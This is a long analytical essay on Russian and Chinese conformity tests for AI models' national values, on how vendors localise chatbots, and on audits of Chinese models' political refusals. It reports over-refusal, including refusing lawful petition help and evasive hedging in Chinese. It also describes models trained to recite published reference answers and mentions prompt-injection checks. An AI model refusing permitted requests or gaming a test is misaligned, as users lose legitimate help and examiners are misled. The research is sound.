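A judge decides one dispute after hearing both sides. In a conformity test, an examiner asks a model hundreds or thousands of questions, checks each answer against a legal standard and counts how many are acceptable. Russia published draft rules for such a test in November 2026, and China has a national standard with precise pass marks. In both countries, the people who write the questions and decide which answers are acceptable have some of the freedom judges have under a good morals clause.

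### Russia's draft examination

For developers who want sovereign or national status, the draft examination that TV Rain reported would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer discloses the model's architecture and number of parameters, and confirms that its servers are in Russia.
2. The developer gives the examiner, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, unlimited access to the model's programming interface (API), so that the institute's software can send it questions automatically.
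3. The institute sets the model a series of test tasks.
4. The institute compares the answers with reference data, partly with the help of evaluator models, which are AI models that grade another model's answers.

Unlimited access is useful because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The examiners can repeat a question many times, or rephrase it, to see whether the answer is stable. But through an API, they see only the answers, not how the developer's training produced them.

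An evaluator model typically receives the question, the answer, a reference answer and marking instructions, and returns a mark. It can grade thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few dozen, and it follows the same instructions for every developer. Its mistakes also spread further than a judge's. If it marks down every answer sympathetic to divorce, it will do so in every examination until somebody notices, whereas a prejudiced judge affects the cases in one courtroom.

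The test tasks would be public and updated at most once a year. TV Rain's report doesn't mention a pass mark, a duty to explain a failure or a right of appeal. A developer who was refused the status could presumably challenge the decision in the ordinary courts, but a judge could do little with a score given without reasons.

### The August plan and the Culture Ministry's guide

Officials and companies had discussed a different procedure in the summer. The security news site SecurityLab (2026) described it in August, drawing on a report in *Vedomosti*. The developer would test its own model using a common risk-based method, then submit the results with its application and a description of the model's architecture and filters. An accredited laboratory would review the results and could run its own checks, such as prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input to make a model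 break its restrictions. The laboratory would send its opinion to the government's commission on digitalisation, and the digital ministry would make the final decision.

According to CNews, the two sides had specifically agreed that independent laboratories would do the testing, rather than one designated organisation, but the November draft names a single organisation. This prevents developers from choosing a lenient laboratory and makes two similar models more likely to get the same result. However, with several laboratories, a developer could have asked for a second opinion, and disagreements between laboratories would have shown which questions had no settled answer.

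Decree 809 already contains a list of values, so the participants in the August talks did not plan a new one. They still had to turn concepts such as civic-mindedness, justice and historical memory into measurable criteria, which SecurityLab called the main unsolved problem. Experts suggested a fixed set of test questions, a requirement for reproducible results, and rules for retesting a model after an update. The digital ministry was to work on the criteria with two security agencies, the FSB and FSTEC.

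CNews reported on 17 August that Yandex had also offered to help, presenting the government with a concept for a national dataset to test models against spiritual and moral values. Yandex knows how to build such tests, but its own model is a likely candidate for national status. If Yandex helps write a test that its model later takes, it could steer the questions, even unintentionally, towards what the model already does well.

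Russian officials already had a procedure for judging conformity with traditional values without a test. The Culture Ministry's guide to assessing projects that seek state support applies to those whose stated aims concern spiritual and moral values, in fields including education, youth work, culture, science and the media. The guide contains no scoring system. Officials assess each project as a whole, including its likely social benefit and the size of its audience, and they involve advisory bodies. A project can be refused support solely because it does not conform to state policy on traditional values.

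The guide includes some safeguards that would also be useful in a test. It recommends that officials state this ground in the text of a refusal, and that they name the policy goals a successful project serves. Anyone with a personal interest in the outcome must take steps to prevent a conflict of interest. Officials may later attend events, read reports and consider complaints from the public to check whether the project matches its description. If the project's content departs from the policy's goals, the organisers may have to return the money.

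The goals are more specific than the list of values. They include protecting marriage as a union of a man and a woman, countering the falsification of history, and discouraging swearing and the excessive use of foreign words. A test question about swearing would be much easier to write than one about mercy. If the examiners choose the values that are easiest to measure, a model could pass by producing polite language and a few approved opinions.

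### China's question banks

China's national standard for the safety of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is recommended rather than mandatory, but according to its introduction it supports the filing, registration, testing and evaluation of services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard used to test their own services, along with universities and a research institute of the public security ministry.

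The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are types of content that violate the core socialist values, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Each provider builds its own banks of test questions to cover these risks and updates them at least once a month.

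| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of the listed risks? | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 for checking by people and 1,000 for checking by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Does the model refuse when it should? | 500 questions on the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination | 300 | At least 95% refused |
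| Does the model answer when it should? | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, customs and heroic martyrs | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model has to meet all of these targets. Without the last test, a model could pass by refusing every question, since a refusal contains no prohibited content. The bank of questions it should answer also prevents a provider from making the model refuse all questions about China's political system.

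These figures differ in force. The 90% mark is in the main text, but the refusal rates and question-bank sizes are in an appendix that the Chinese original, SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), marks as informative. The main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others.

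The test covers the model as well as the service around it. The 90% mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any further processing. A provider therefore cannot reach it by adding an output filter to a model whose direct output falls short. The provider also has to check its data before training. It may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample contains illegal or unhealthy information. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

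The standard also partly answers a question that article 4 of the Interim Measures leaves open, which is whether a neutral answer upholds the core socialist values. The eight risks under that heading closely follow the prohibitions in article 4, such as inciting separatism or harming the national image. None of them is a failure to promote patriotism, harmony or any other of the twelve values. A chatbot that neutrally compares how several countries choose their leaders would pass, unless the person marking the answer thought it harmed the national image. For the test, then, the drafters turned a duty to uphold values mainly into a duty to avoid certain content, which brings it closer to a good morals clause.

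It is less clear how far companies follow the standard. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### What a pass mark can hide

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 90%. Sixty of the questions concern contested family matters, such as divorce, inheritance and whether to have children. A model that gives unacceptable answers to all 60 and acceptable answers to the rest scores 94% and passes.

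A model can fail every question on a subject and still pass if that subject makes up no more than a tenth of the test and the model does well on the rest. The Chinese standard requires at least 50 questions on each risk concerning core values or discrimination. In a bank of 2,000 questions, 50 is 2.5%. A model that fails all the questions on gender discrimination, and no others, would score about 97.5% on a random sample. If it failed every question in three such categories, it would still score about 92.5% on average.

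The refusal tests have the same weakness. Suppose a bank has 500 questions that a model should refuse, with 20 on each risk. A model that answers every question about terrorism but refuses all the others has a refusal rate of 96%, which is above the 95% needed to pass. Similarly, if 20 of the 500 questions a model should answer are about Chinese history, a model that refuses only those has a refusal rate of 4%, which is below the 5% limit.

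An examiner could solve this by setting a minimum score for each subject, such as 80% on the family questions, as well as an overall mark. The Chinese test of answers sets a minimum number of questions for each risk but no minimum score. The regulator can still object to individual answers, because the Interim Measures prohibit certain content however rarely a model produces it. A provider whose model scored 94% therefore cannot use that score to defend a failed answer that promotes ethnic hatred.

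A single pass mark can also let a developer keep answers that the examiners reject. If Russia chose 90%, a model could disagree with the examiners about all 60 family questions and still obtain its status. A separate minimum for each subject would prevent this, which makes more sense for some subjects than for others. Few people would want a model to pass after failing every question about terrorism, but there are good reasons to tolerate disagreement about who should inherit a house.

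A test averages a model's results over many questions, while a court decides each case separately. If a judge wrongly declares a will void, it doesn't help the woman who loses the house that the same judge decided 94% of the year's other cases correctly. She can, however, appeal her own case. A user who receives a bad answer about inheritance has no part in the model's test, and the developer has little reason to complain once the model has passed.

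### May a man leave his estate to his mistress?

Suppose one of the 60 family questions is "May a man leave his estate to his mistress?", and the reference answer is "No, because he has a duty to his family." "May" could refer to law or to morality. Under Russia's Civil Code, people can leave their property to anyone they choose, apart from a compulsory share for certain relatives and dependants who are under age or unable to work. A legally accurate answer would begin with "yes", but an examiner thinking of the "strong family" in Decree 809 might want a "no". The Russian examination covers conformity with both legislation and traditional values, and the developer cannot learn from a single reference answer which should come first when they seem to conflict.

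The opposite reference answer, "Yes, he may", would be just as unsatisfactory. It would suit a French court since 2004, but the court in Luzhou held such a will void. Before deciding, a judge would want to know at least the following:

- Which country's law governs the estate?
- How much of the property did the man own, and how much already belongs to his wife?
- Does the law reserve a share for anyone, and does that depend on whether they can work?
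- Were the couple living together or had they separated long ago, and who looked after him when he was ill?
- Did the other woman know about the gift, and does the law of that country treat her knowledge or his motive as relevant?
- Who is challenging the will, and do they want the court to set aside all of it or only part?

Courts have disagreed about which of these facts matter, but they have rarely ignored all of them. The item covers both a man who abandons a sick wife for someone he met two months ago and a man who, after twenty years of separation, leaves a small flat to the woman who nursed him. Many people would disapprove of the first man's will but approve of the second man's.

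A careful chatbot might reply that the answer depends on the country and the family's circumstances, explain the usual rules and ask where the man lives. An evaluator model that compares this reply with a one-sentence reference answer could easily mark it as evasive. If the developer then trains the model to do better on the test, it may learn to give everybody the same confident answer, which would improve its score but leave users worse off.

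The examiners could improve the item by describing a particular family instead of asking one abstract question. They could then change a single fact and check whether the model's answer changes when the law makes that fact relevant. They could also replace the reference answer with a list of points that a good reply should cover, and accept more than one conclusion. These changes would test the model's reasoning as well as its opinion.

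Test items that vary the facts of a story require many questions. If five facts can each be true or false, the story has 32 versions, and two such stories would already exceed the 60 questions on family matters. Test writers would have to choose a few informative combinations, which means deciding in advance which facts are important. A judge can wait to decide that until a real family brings the facts to court.

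### Do the lessons of the courts carry over?

Someone who wants to apply the experience of the courts to these tests could argue as follows:

1. A good morals clause and a national-values duty are both open standards.
2. Whoever applies an open standard supplies much of its content.
3. When courts do this, they are constrained by the facts of the case, the arguments of opposing parties, the duty to give reasons and the possibility of appeal.
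4. A conformity test may lack these constraints.

If all this is true, the people who write and mark the test have discretion much like that of judges, but with fewer checks on it.

The standards leave room for interpretation. A judge or examiner applying Decree 809 still has to decide what "mercy" or "justice" requires in a given situation, even though the decree's list of values appears more definite than a bare reference to good morals. The Chinese test leaves less room because the drafters replaced the twelve values with kinds of prohibited content. But providers still have to decide what harms the national image, and one of the eight risks is any other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

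Recent Russian discussion shows how much content the interpreter can add. In the magazine *Expert*, Kugaevskikh (2026), who teaches at ITMO University, wrote that specialists were still working out the criteria for judging models. He complained that Sberbank's GigaChat drew Winnie-the-Pooh as the yellow Disney bear rather than the one from the Soviet cartoon. He wanted models to retain the Disney version but treat it as secondary. He also wanted Dostoevsky and Tolstoy to come before foreign writers and philosophers when a user asks about the meaning of life.

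The preference for the Soviet bear is one lecturer's opinion, not official policy. But a reader of Decree 809 could not work out from the phrase "historical memory and the continuity of generations" which bear a chatbot should draw. If an examiner put that question in the test, the lecturer's preference would become part of the conformity requirement without any change to the law or the decree.

A court that gives reasons and allows appeals can still be unjust. German judges heard parties and gave reasons under Hitler too, as in the case of the Jewish merchant in Hamburg. Reasons and appeals make a court's mistakes easier to find and correct, but only if critics are free to point them out and a higher court is willing to listen, as eventually happened in West Germany.

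Whether a test lacks these constraints depends on how officials design it. Examiners can supply more facts by writing longer questions, and can publish reasons with the reference answers, as a court does with a judgment. The Chinese standard provides some of these constraints, because a provider must establish criteria for recognising each of the 31 risks. The Russian government could adopt the Culture Ministry's recommendation to state the ground for a refusal, and could let developers challenge individual reference answers before an independent panel.

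An opposing side is harder to provide in a model test than in a court case. In a dispute over a will, the widow and the other woman each have a strong reason to argue their side. A developer mainly wants its model to pass. If it disagrees with the reference answer about the mistress, changing the model will usually be cheaper than arguing. The people with the most to lose from a bad answer are users, such as a woman who wants to know whether she can keep the flat her partner left her, and nobody represents them in the examination. Developers and others can comment on the draft Russian rules in general, but such comments don't replace having someone defend a particular answer.

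Under China's procedure, a provider can write the questions, run the test and mark the answers itself. It may be stricter than the authorities would be, to stay out of trouble, and there would be no official decision for a court to review. If a judge reads a good morals clause too broadly, by contrast, the losing party can appeal the judgment.

Courts have shown that open moral standards give a great deal of power to those who interpret them, and this is likely to be true of examiners as well. A government that wants to correct mistakes in its tests can learn from how courts corrected theirs, but the courts' experience is less helpful for predicting what will happen if a government does not want such corrections.

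### Are tests more predictable than judges?

A supporter of testing could reply that court decisions are hard to predict too, as the German rulings on wills for lovers show. Under the Russian draft, the test tasks would be public and the same for every applicant. A developer could run them privately, correct the model and apply once it was confident of passing. This is an advantage, especially for a small company that cannot afford to guess wrong about what officials want.

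A developer that can predict its score may still not know what the standard requires. It may know the right answers to 1,000 questions and not know how an official would judge the next one. Lawyers also learn from a limited number of cases, but judges explain their decisions, and lawyers can apply those explanations to new facts. Reference answers without reasons give the developer much less to apply to new questions.

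Public questions also let a model pass without understanding. A developer can train it on the published answers until it recites the approved view of the mistress, yet it may give an unrelated reply to a slightly different question about a long-term partner. China's monthly updates make this harder but also make the test somewhat less predictable. Russia's yearly limit makes the test more predictable, though it could also leave outdated reference answers in use for longer.

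When examiners test a model on a random sample of questions, chance affects whether it passes. Suppose a model would give an acceptable answer to 89% of the questions in a bank of 2,000, just below the Chinese pass mark. If the examiners draw 1,000 at random, the sample will contain 110 questions the model answers unacceptably on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The model passes if there are 100 or fewer, which happens about 9% of the time. If the provider could repeat the test with a new sample twice and keep the best of the three results, the chance of passing would rise to about 24%. This random variation is small compared with the differences between judges, but a rule on repeat attempts would still be useful.

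A model's test result may depend on the language of the test. In August 2026 the magazine Profile reported on a Russian study of the cultural values that models acquire from the people who train them. The study found that the language of a question influenced the answer more than the choice of model did. A model that passes in Russian may therefore answer differently in Tatar or English. The Chinese standard addresses this by requiring question banks to cover every language the service supports. Courts also have problems with translation, but a court does not usually reach a different view of a will because a witness spoke another language.

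### Legal methods for AI models

Another reply is that models could learn from the methods lawyers use. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to use law in the design of AI systems. These include having a model comply with legal rules and adapting methods of legal interpretation to help it deal with situations that its instructions do not cover.

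The survey describes several such methods. A model can reason by analogy from earlier decisions, as a lawyer does with precedents. It can follow canons of construction, conventions for reading legal texts, such as interpreting a general word in light of the specific words around it. It can also interpret a rule according to its purpose, or choose the reading that best fits broader principles such as justice and fairness. Kolt and colleagues cite He and colleagues (2025) for the idea that such tools could reduce ambiguity in the written principles that developers use to train models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

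With these methods, a model could answer the question about the mistress much better than with a memorised "no". If it had access to earlier cases, it could find that courts have often distinguished between a long relationship and a payment for sex, and that some no longer do. It could also list the facts that would change the result. If it had to work out the applicable law, its answer could include a question about where the man lived, since Kolt and colleagues treat the choice of jurisdiction as one of the decisions designers have to make before a model can comply with law.

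Evaluator models could use the same methods. An examiner could keep a public collection of marked answers, each with an explanation, and instruct the evaluator model to compare each new answer with the most similar earlier ones. A developer whose model failed could then point to an earlier answer that had passed and ask what the difference was. German lawyers gained a similar way to compare cases when judges sorted their decisions into case groups.

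Kolt and colleagues are more cautious about methods that require moral judgment. They wrote that AI systems could not yet make the complex normative judgments involved, though they expected this to change as models improved. Complying with a national-values duty consists mainly of making such judgments. Canons of construction, which may help a model read a tax statute, give it little help with "high moral ideals".

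Better reasoning would also not settle who has the authority to decide. Skill in legal method did not protect German law after 1933. If an examiner can change a reference answer without giving a reason, a model that interprets Decree 809 skillfully will still fail whenever its reading differs from the examiner's.

Kolt and colleagues base their argument for legal alignment on law's public legitimacy. They have in mind democracies under the rule of law, where legal rules ideally come from transparent and accountable processes, and they regard compliance with those rules as the minimum, not all, of good behaviour. A list of values that a president issues by decree or a ruling party adopts at a congress has a weaker claim to such legitimacy. Developers in Russia and China can still use the methods of interpretation, but they would need another argument for treating the official reading as the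 right one.

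## How do vendors comply with national-values rules?

A company that sells the same chatbot in many countries can respond to a national-values duty in five ways. It can filter the answers that users in one country see, add local instructions to the system prompt, fine-tune a separate version, use a local company's approved model, or stay out of the market. The first three are forms of jurisdiction-specific alignment, which means making a model behave differently depending on the legal territory where people use it. Chinese and Russian developers have less choice because the country that imposes the duty is also their main market.

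### Filters and local instructions

A filter is usually the cheapest option because the vendor keeps one model for the whole world and can add or remove blocked subjects when a law changes. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI plans to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI would adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content and tell users when a restriction applies. It could do this with a filter.

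The drawback of filters is that they can block requests the law allows. Albergotti imagines a country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law. Asking about gay rights is not promotion, so a filter that reacts to the subject would block more than this law prohibits.

Chinese companies filter too, partly because the authorities tell them to. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the internet regulator's account of a campaign against the misuse of AI that ran from April to July 2025. Companies such as 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content. Baichuan, which develops its own models, stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules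 for collecting text from the web. The regulator therefore wanted changes to training data as well as filters.

Adding local instructions to the system prompt costs little more than a filter, but the effects are harder to predict. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, traced a series of antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok to a few lines of instructions, including one that told it not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. Although xAI was not trying to comply with any national law, a vendor that instructed a model to respect "the strong family" would run a similar risk, because the model might apply the phrase to questions about divorce, domestic violence or tax that the vendor had not considered.

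In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover the instructions that other businesses write for chatbots they build on OpenAI's models.

### A separate version for one country

OpenAI is also working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the UAE government. According to Albergotti, it is expected to speak the local dialect of Arabic well and may restrict some content. Someone involved in the project said the UAE wants the chatbot to follow the monarchy's political line. G42 is itself close to the monarchy, as its chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

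OpenAI fine-tunes an existing model because training a new one for each country would cost too much. Fine-tuning is still more expensive than a filter, because the vendor has to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests whenever it replaces the underlying model, and the work grows with every country that wants its own version. The vendor also has more to lose commercially if it refuses a request. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

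Vendors can adapt a chatbot to a country without censoring it. In Estonia, OpenAI is piloting a ChatGPT for students that incorporates the national curriculum and local teaching methods. The pilot and the UAE project reflect a wider effort to adapt ChatGPT to particular countries, and the company's OpenAI for Countries programme offers governments "customized ChatGPT to citizens". Governments can describe both better Arabic and answers more favourable to them as localisation.

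### What the companies' own rules say about national law

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by authority, from "root" rules that nobody can override down to "guidelines" that a model may set aside if the context suggests it. Localisation may not override anything above a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The exception does not distinguish between laws debated by a parliament and laws decreed by a ruler.

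OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) says that localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. ChatGPT will also identify any information that OpenAI has added.

These notices are a safeguard, because a user who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere. They work best for rules that prohibit particular content, and much less well for a duty to promote values. Suppose a woman asks whether to give up her career to have a third child, and the law requires the answer to favour a large family. The vendor could comply by using warmer words for having the child, mentioning the advantages of that option first and giving the other option less space. This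 would change the balance of the answer without adding or removing any single piece of information, so it is hard to say what the notice would contain. OpenAI would then have to break its promise on balance, rely on the exception for legal compliance or refuse the government's demand.

The promises on facts and notices also apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages other developers, and organisations that manage their own ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow these further principles but does not require it. Its "red-line principles" apply everywhere and rule out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and eroding people's participation in civic life. If the UAE government's version counts as an organisation's product, OpenAI could make it favour a political position without breaking the promise on facts, as long as it stayed within the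 red lines. People in the UAE could still compare it with the global version.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on the model's judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to act like a conscientious professional, which includes following relevant laws, but with conscience as a backstop in case the law allows something morally catastrophic. A law that requires a favourable answer about marriage would fall far short of that threshold, so the backstop gives little guidance on the ordinary demands of a national-values duty.

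### Local partners and withdrawal

A foreign company that sells phones or cars in China can avoid these problems by using a Chinese model. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for its phones in China. The foreign company then doesn't have to work out for itself what the core socialist values require, and its partner already knows the regulator. Alibaba's cloud business helped draft the testing standard. But the foreign company gives up control over answers that appear under its own brand, and the same phone may answer differently depending on whether it was bought in Shanghai or Singapore.

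A vendor that withdraws loses the whole market but can keep a single set of rules. Clear examples are hard to find, because companies usually have several reasons to leave and governments often act first. Pan and Xu note that China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, before the Interim Measures existed. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate, but it cited legal and security risks rather than Chinese values. Withdrawal also does little for the users left behind, who will probably turn to a local chatbot that complies.

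### Russian models with foreign parts

Russian developers can hardly leave their own market, and few can afford to build everything themselves. In reviews of the March draft, three business associations said that no model then operating in Russia met all the criteria for "sovereign" status, because every Russian-developed model relied on foreign components and open datasets. Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs and restrict access* (2026) also reports that the oil company Rosneft considered the requirement technically unworkable, because open sources contained too little Russian-language data and Russia had not yet built the necessary computing infrastructure.

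Two months later, an industry source thought that Sberbank's GigaChat qualified as sovereign and Yandex's model as national. The government had rewritten the criteria in the meantime, so both assessments may have been reasonable, though the associations also had an interest in calling the first version impossible to meet.

Yandex openly used the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model, as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025. Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. Starting from existing weights saves a developer much of the cost of training, and the final Russian law allows it for national models. But a model built on Chinese weights may inherit tendencies shaped by China's rules, so developers like Yandex need to know how strong those tendencies are.

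### What audits of Chinese models have found

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations for each model. The questions drew on Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. When the researchers asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%.

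The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals. Some answers were completely wrong. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Such errors are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American models' range of 6 to 10%. A model may also invent an answer because its training data contained little about the person, although earlier censorship could be why the data was sparse.

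Language explained only part of the difference. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. But seven of the nine models dated from 2023, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about the models people use now.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a more careful design. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Some involved only expressing an opinion, while others involved organising people, for example to sign a petition. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. A general reluctance to discuss politics therefore cannot explain why a model helps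 with one version and refuses another.

The table shows the share of English-language requests that the models explicitly refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one Chinese and one American | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

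Kimi, a Chinese model, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and referred the user to official channels.

The American models also treated China differently, though by a smaller margin than the Chinese models. They refused almost no requests set elsewhere, but more than a fifth of those set in China. Nearly all the requests they refused were about organising people rather than expressing an opinion. They may have learned to refuse these because organising a protest in China could endanger the user. A model can evidently become more cautious about a country without having to comply with its law, so one cannot attribute all of the Chinese models' 62-point gap to regulation.

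In Chinese, the models avoided the request without openly refusing it in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. For example, they gave heavily qualified advice or recommended official channels. The gap in explicit refusals between China and the foreign democracy shrank by about 42 points. An auditor who counted only refusals would greatly overestimate how helpful the models were in Chinese. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret images.

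Western and Russian vendors' models leave things out, as Chinese ones do. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from these three groups about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In all three groups they found both outright refusals and answers that omitted or played down important facts, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. Models rarely did much of both, so a low refusal rate may mean only that the vendor prefers omission.

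Models also differ in how favourably they describe politically relevant people. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 such people and measured how favourable each description was. The results varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question. But developers under the same laws still have room for commercial choices. American models differed from one another on progressive values, although no law required their developers to take a particular side, and Chinese models aimed at an international audience differed from those aimed at users in China.

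### Do restrictions travel with the weights?

A filter runs on the vendor's servers, so someone who downloads a model's weights does not receive the filter. The weights do include whatever the model learned in training or fine-tuning. If a Brazilian company builds a customer-service chatbot on a Chinese open-weight model, the chatbot could therefore refuse political questions that no Brazilian law restricts.

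A study by Liu and colleagues suggests that at least some political caution is built into a model's weights. The two open-weight models they tested, a Qwen model and Meta's Llama, together refused 36.8% of requests set in China and 22.2% of those set in a foreign democracy, a gap of almost 15 points. If Llama had treated all the places alike, Qwen's own gap would have been about 29 points, but Llama may also have refused more requests set in China, as other American models did. Both models were small and old compared with the Chinese services in the study, and the result does not show that a downloaded model is as restrictive as the same company's online service.

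A filter restricts only what people see when they use the vendor's service. If the vendor instead fine-tunes the model and publishes the weights, one country's rules also shape the answers given to people elsewhere, who cannot vote on those rules and may not know about them. The Chinese standard tests a model's direct output, which favours fine-tuning over filters.

### Do vague duties make vendors refuse too much?

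Legal scholars have long predicted that a company liable for other people's speech will remove too much of it, because the company bears the penalty for leaving something up while somebody else bears the loss when it is taken down. Liu and colleagues apply this idea, known as collateral censorship, to AI models. Suppose a provider gains 1 unit from answering a question, gains nothing from refusing, and would lose 10,000 units if penalized. It should refuse whenever the chance of a penalty exceeds 1 in 10,000. The provider can be nearly certain that most questions are safe if the rule is precise, but if the rule is vague, the chance of a penalty may exceed that threshold for many harmless questions.

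A regulator can reduce the problem by penalizing refusals. In the same calculation, if the provider incurs a penalty of 9 units for a refusal, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000, and the provider does better by answering many more questions. China's standard creates such a penalty by capping refusals at 5% of the questions that a model ought to answer.

Some of the evidence supports the prediction. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study refused an average of 42% of requests to criticise a government across the three kinds of place, even when the user did not ask for help organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often tolerated criticism and concentrated on posts that could bring people together. The models could recognise this distinction. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three models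 that never refused the task correctly labelled 95% of the requests that only sought criticism as not mobilising anyone.

Refusing criticism may not go beyond what the law requires, however. The Interim Measures prohibit content that damages the national image, and an official could apply that to a sharply worded complaint. When a rule is vague, nobody can say exactly where over-compliance begins. Better evidence of over-compliance is that the Chinese models refused 24% of requests that merely expressed support for a government, since it is hard to see which value a statement of support would offend.

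Other findings point the other way:

- **Less sensitive topics.** Pan and Xu chose 30 topics that people in China can discuss publicly or on which the official position is well known, such as regulations and historical events. Chinese models refused these much less often than the full set of questions, and differed much less from American models. Their developers had not simply made them avoid politics.
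- **Differences between companies.** The refusal rates of the four Chinese models ranged from 10 to 60%. The lowest belonged to a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect, which suggests that the law mattered, but the model's academic origins may also explain its openness. Among the other three, which came later, the highest rate was still almost twice the lowest. The same vague duty evidently leads some companies to refuse far more than others.
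- **Caution without a duty.** *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1, an American model, also refused political content with negligible malicious intent. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it wary of anything that resembles them, whatever the law says.
- **A weak overall difference.** Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political ones, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance with only eight models, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American ones.

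Liu and colleagues mention three possible causes of the excessive refusals: developers' uncertainty about the rules, spillover from ordinary safety training, and the content of the training data. Neither their experiment nor Pan and Xu's can separate these causes. Current evidence indicates that Chinese models refuse some requests that pose no obvious threat to anyone, and that vague rules probably contribute, though how much is unknown.

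Researchers could learn more by testing the same company's models before and after a rule became clearer. China's standard, in force since November 2025, allows this comparison. The 2026 models that Liu and colleagues tested still refused many requests, but this doesn't prove that the standard's limit on refusals has failed. Providers choose which questions the limit covers, and they are unlikely to include requests for help with a petition.

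Excessive refusals can also harm the government that wanted the restrictions. Liu and colleagues point out that rulers learn about corruption and failed policies from public criticism. A model that refuses to help a villager complain about a local official protects the official, and the government may hear about the problem later or not at all.

### Russian businesses and "high moral ideals"

In Russia, companies complained about vagueness before the rules took effect. More than 150 experts commented on the March draft, including representatives of Rosneft, the mobile operator MegaFon and the online retailer Wildberries. They warned that the bill would raise costs, delay products, drive development abroad and restrict Russians' access to technologies such as diagnostic tools.

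The Association of European Businesses made the most direct objection to the values clause. According to Meduza, its representatives said that "high moral ideals", "the strong family" and the priority of the spiritual over the material were not legal categories, and so could not be the basis for legally significant decisions, such as whether a model may enter the market.

Taken literally, this objection would also rule out "good morals" clauses, which are no more precise and on which courts have based legally significant decisions for centuries. Russia's Constitutional Court accepted "morality" as definite enough for article 169 of the Civil Code, but mainly because the article requires that a party knowingly sought an immoral result. A developer's intent doesn't matter when its model fails an examination. The association's case is stronger when read as a complaint about missing safeguards.

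Banks were more worried about timing. In April, the news site www1.ru (2026) reported that the Association of Russian Banks had asked the digital ministry to postpone the requirements until at least March 2028, and the most complex ones until September 2029. The association wanted the government to start with support and pilot projects, then introduce rules for high-risk uses, and only then full control.

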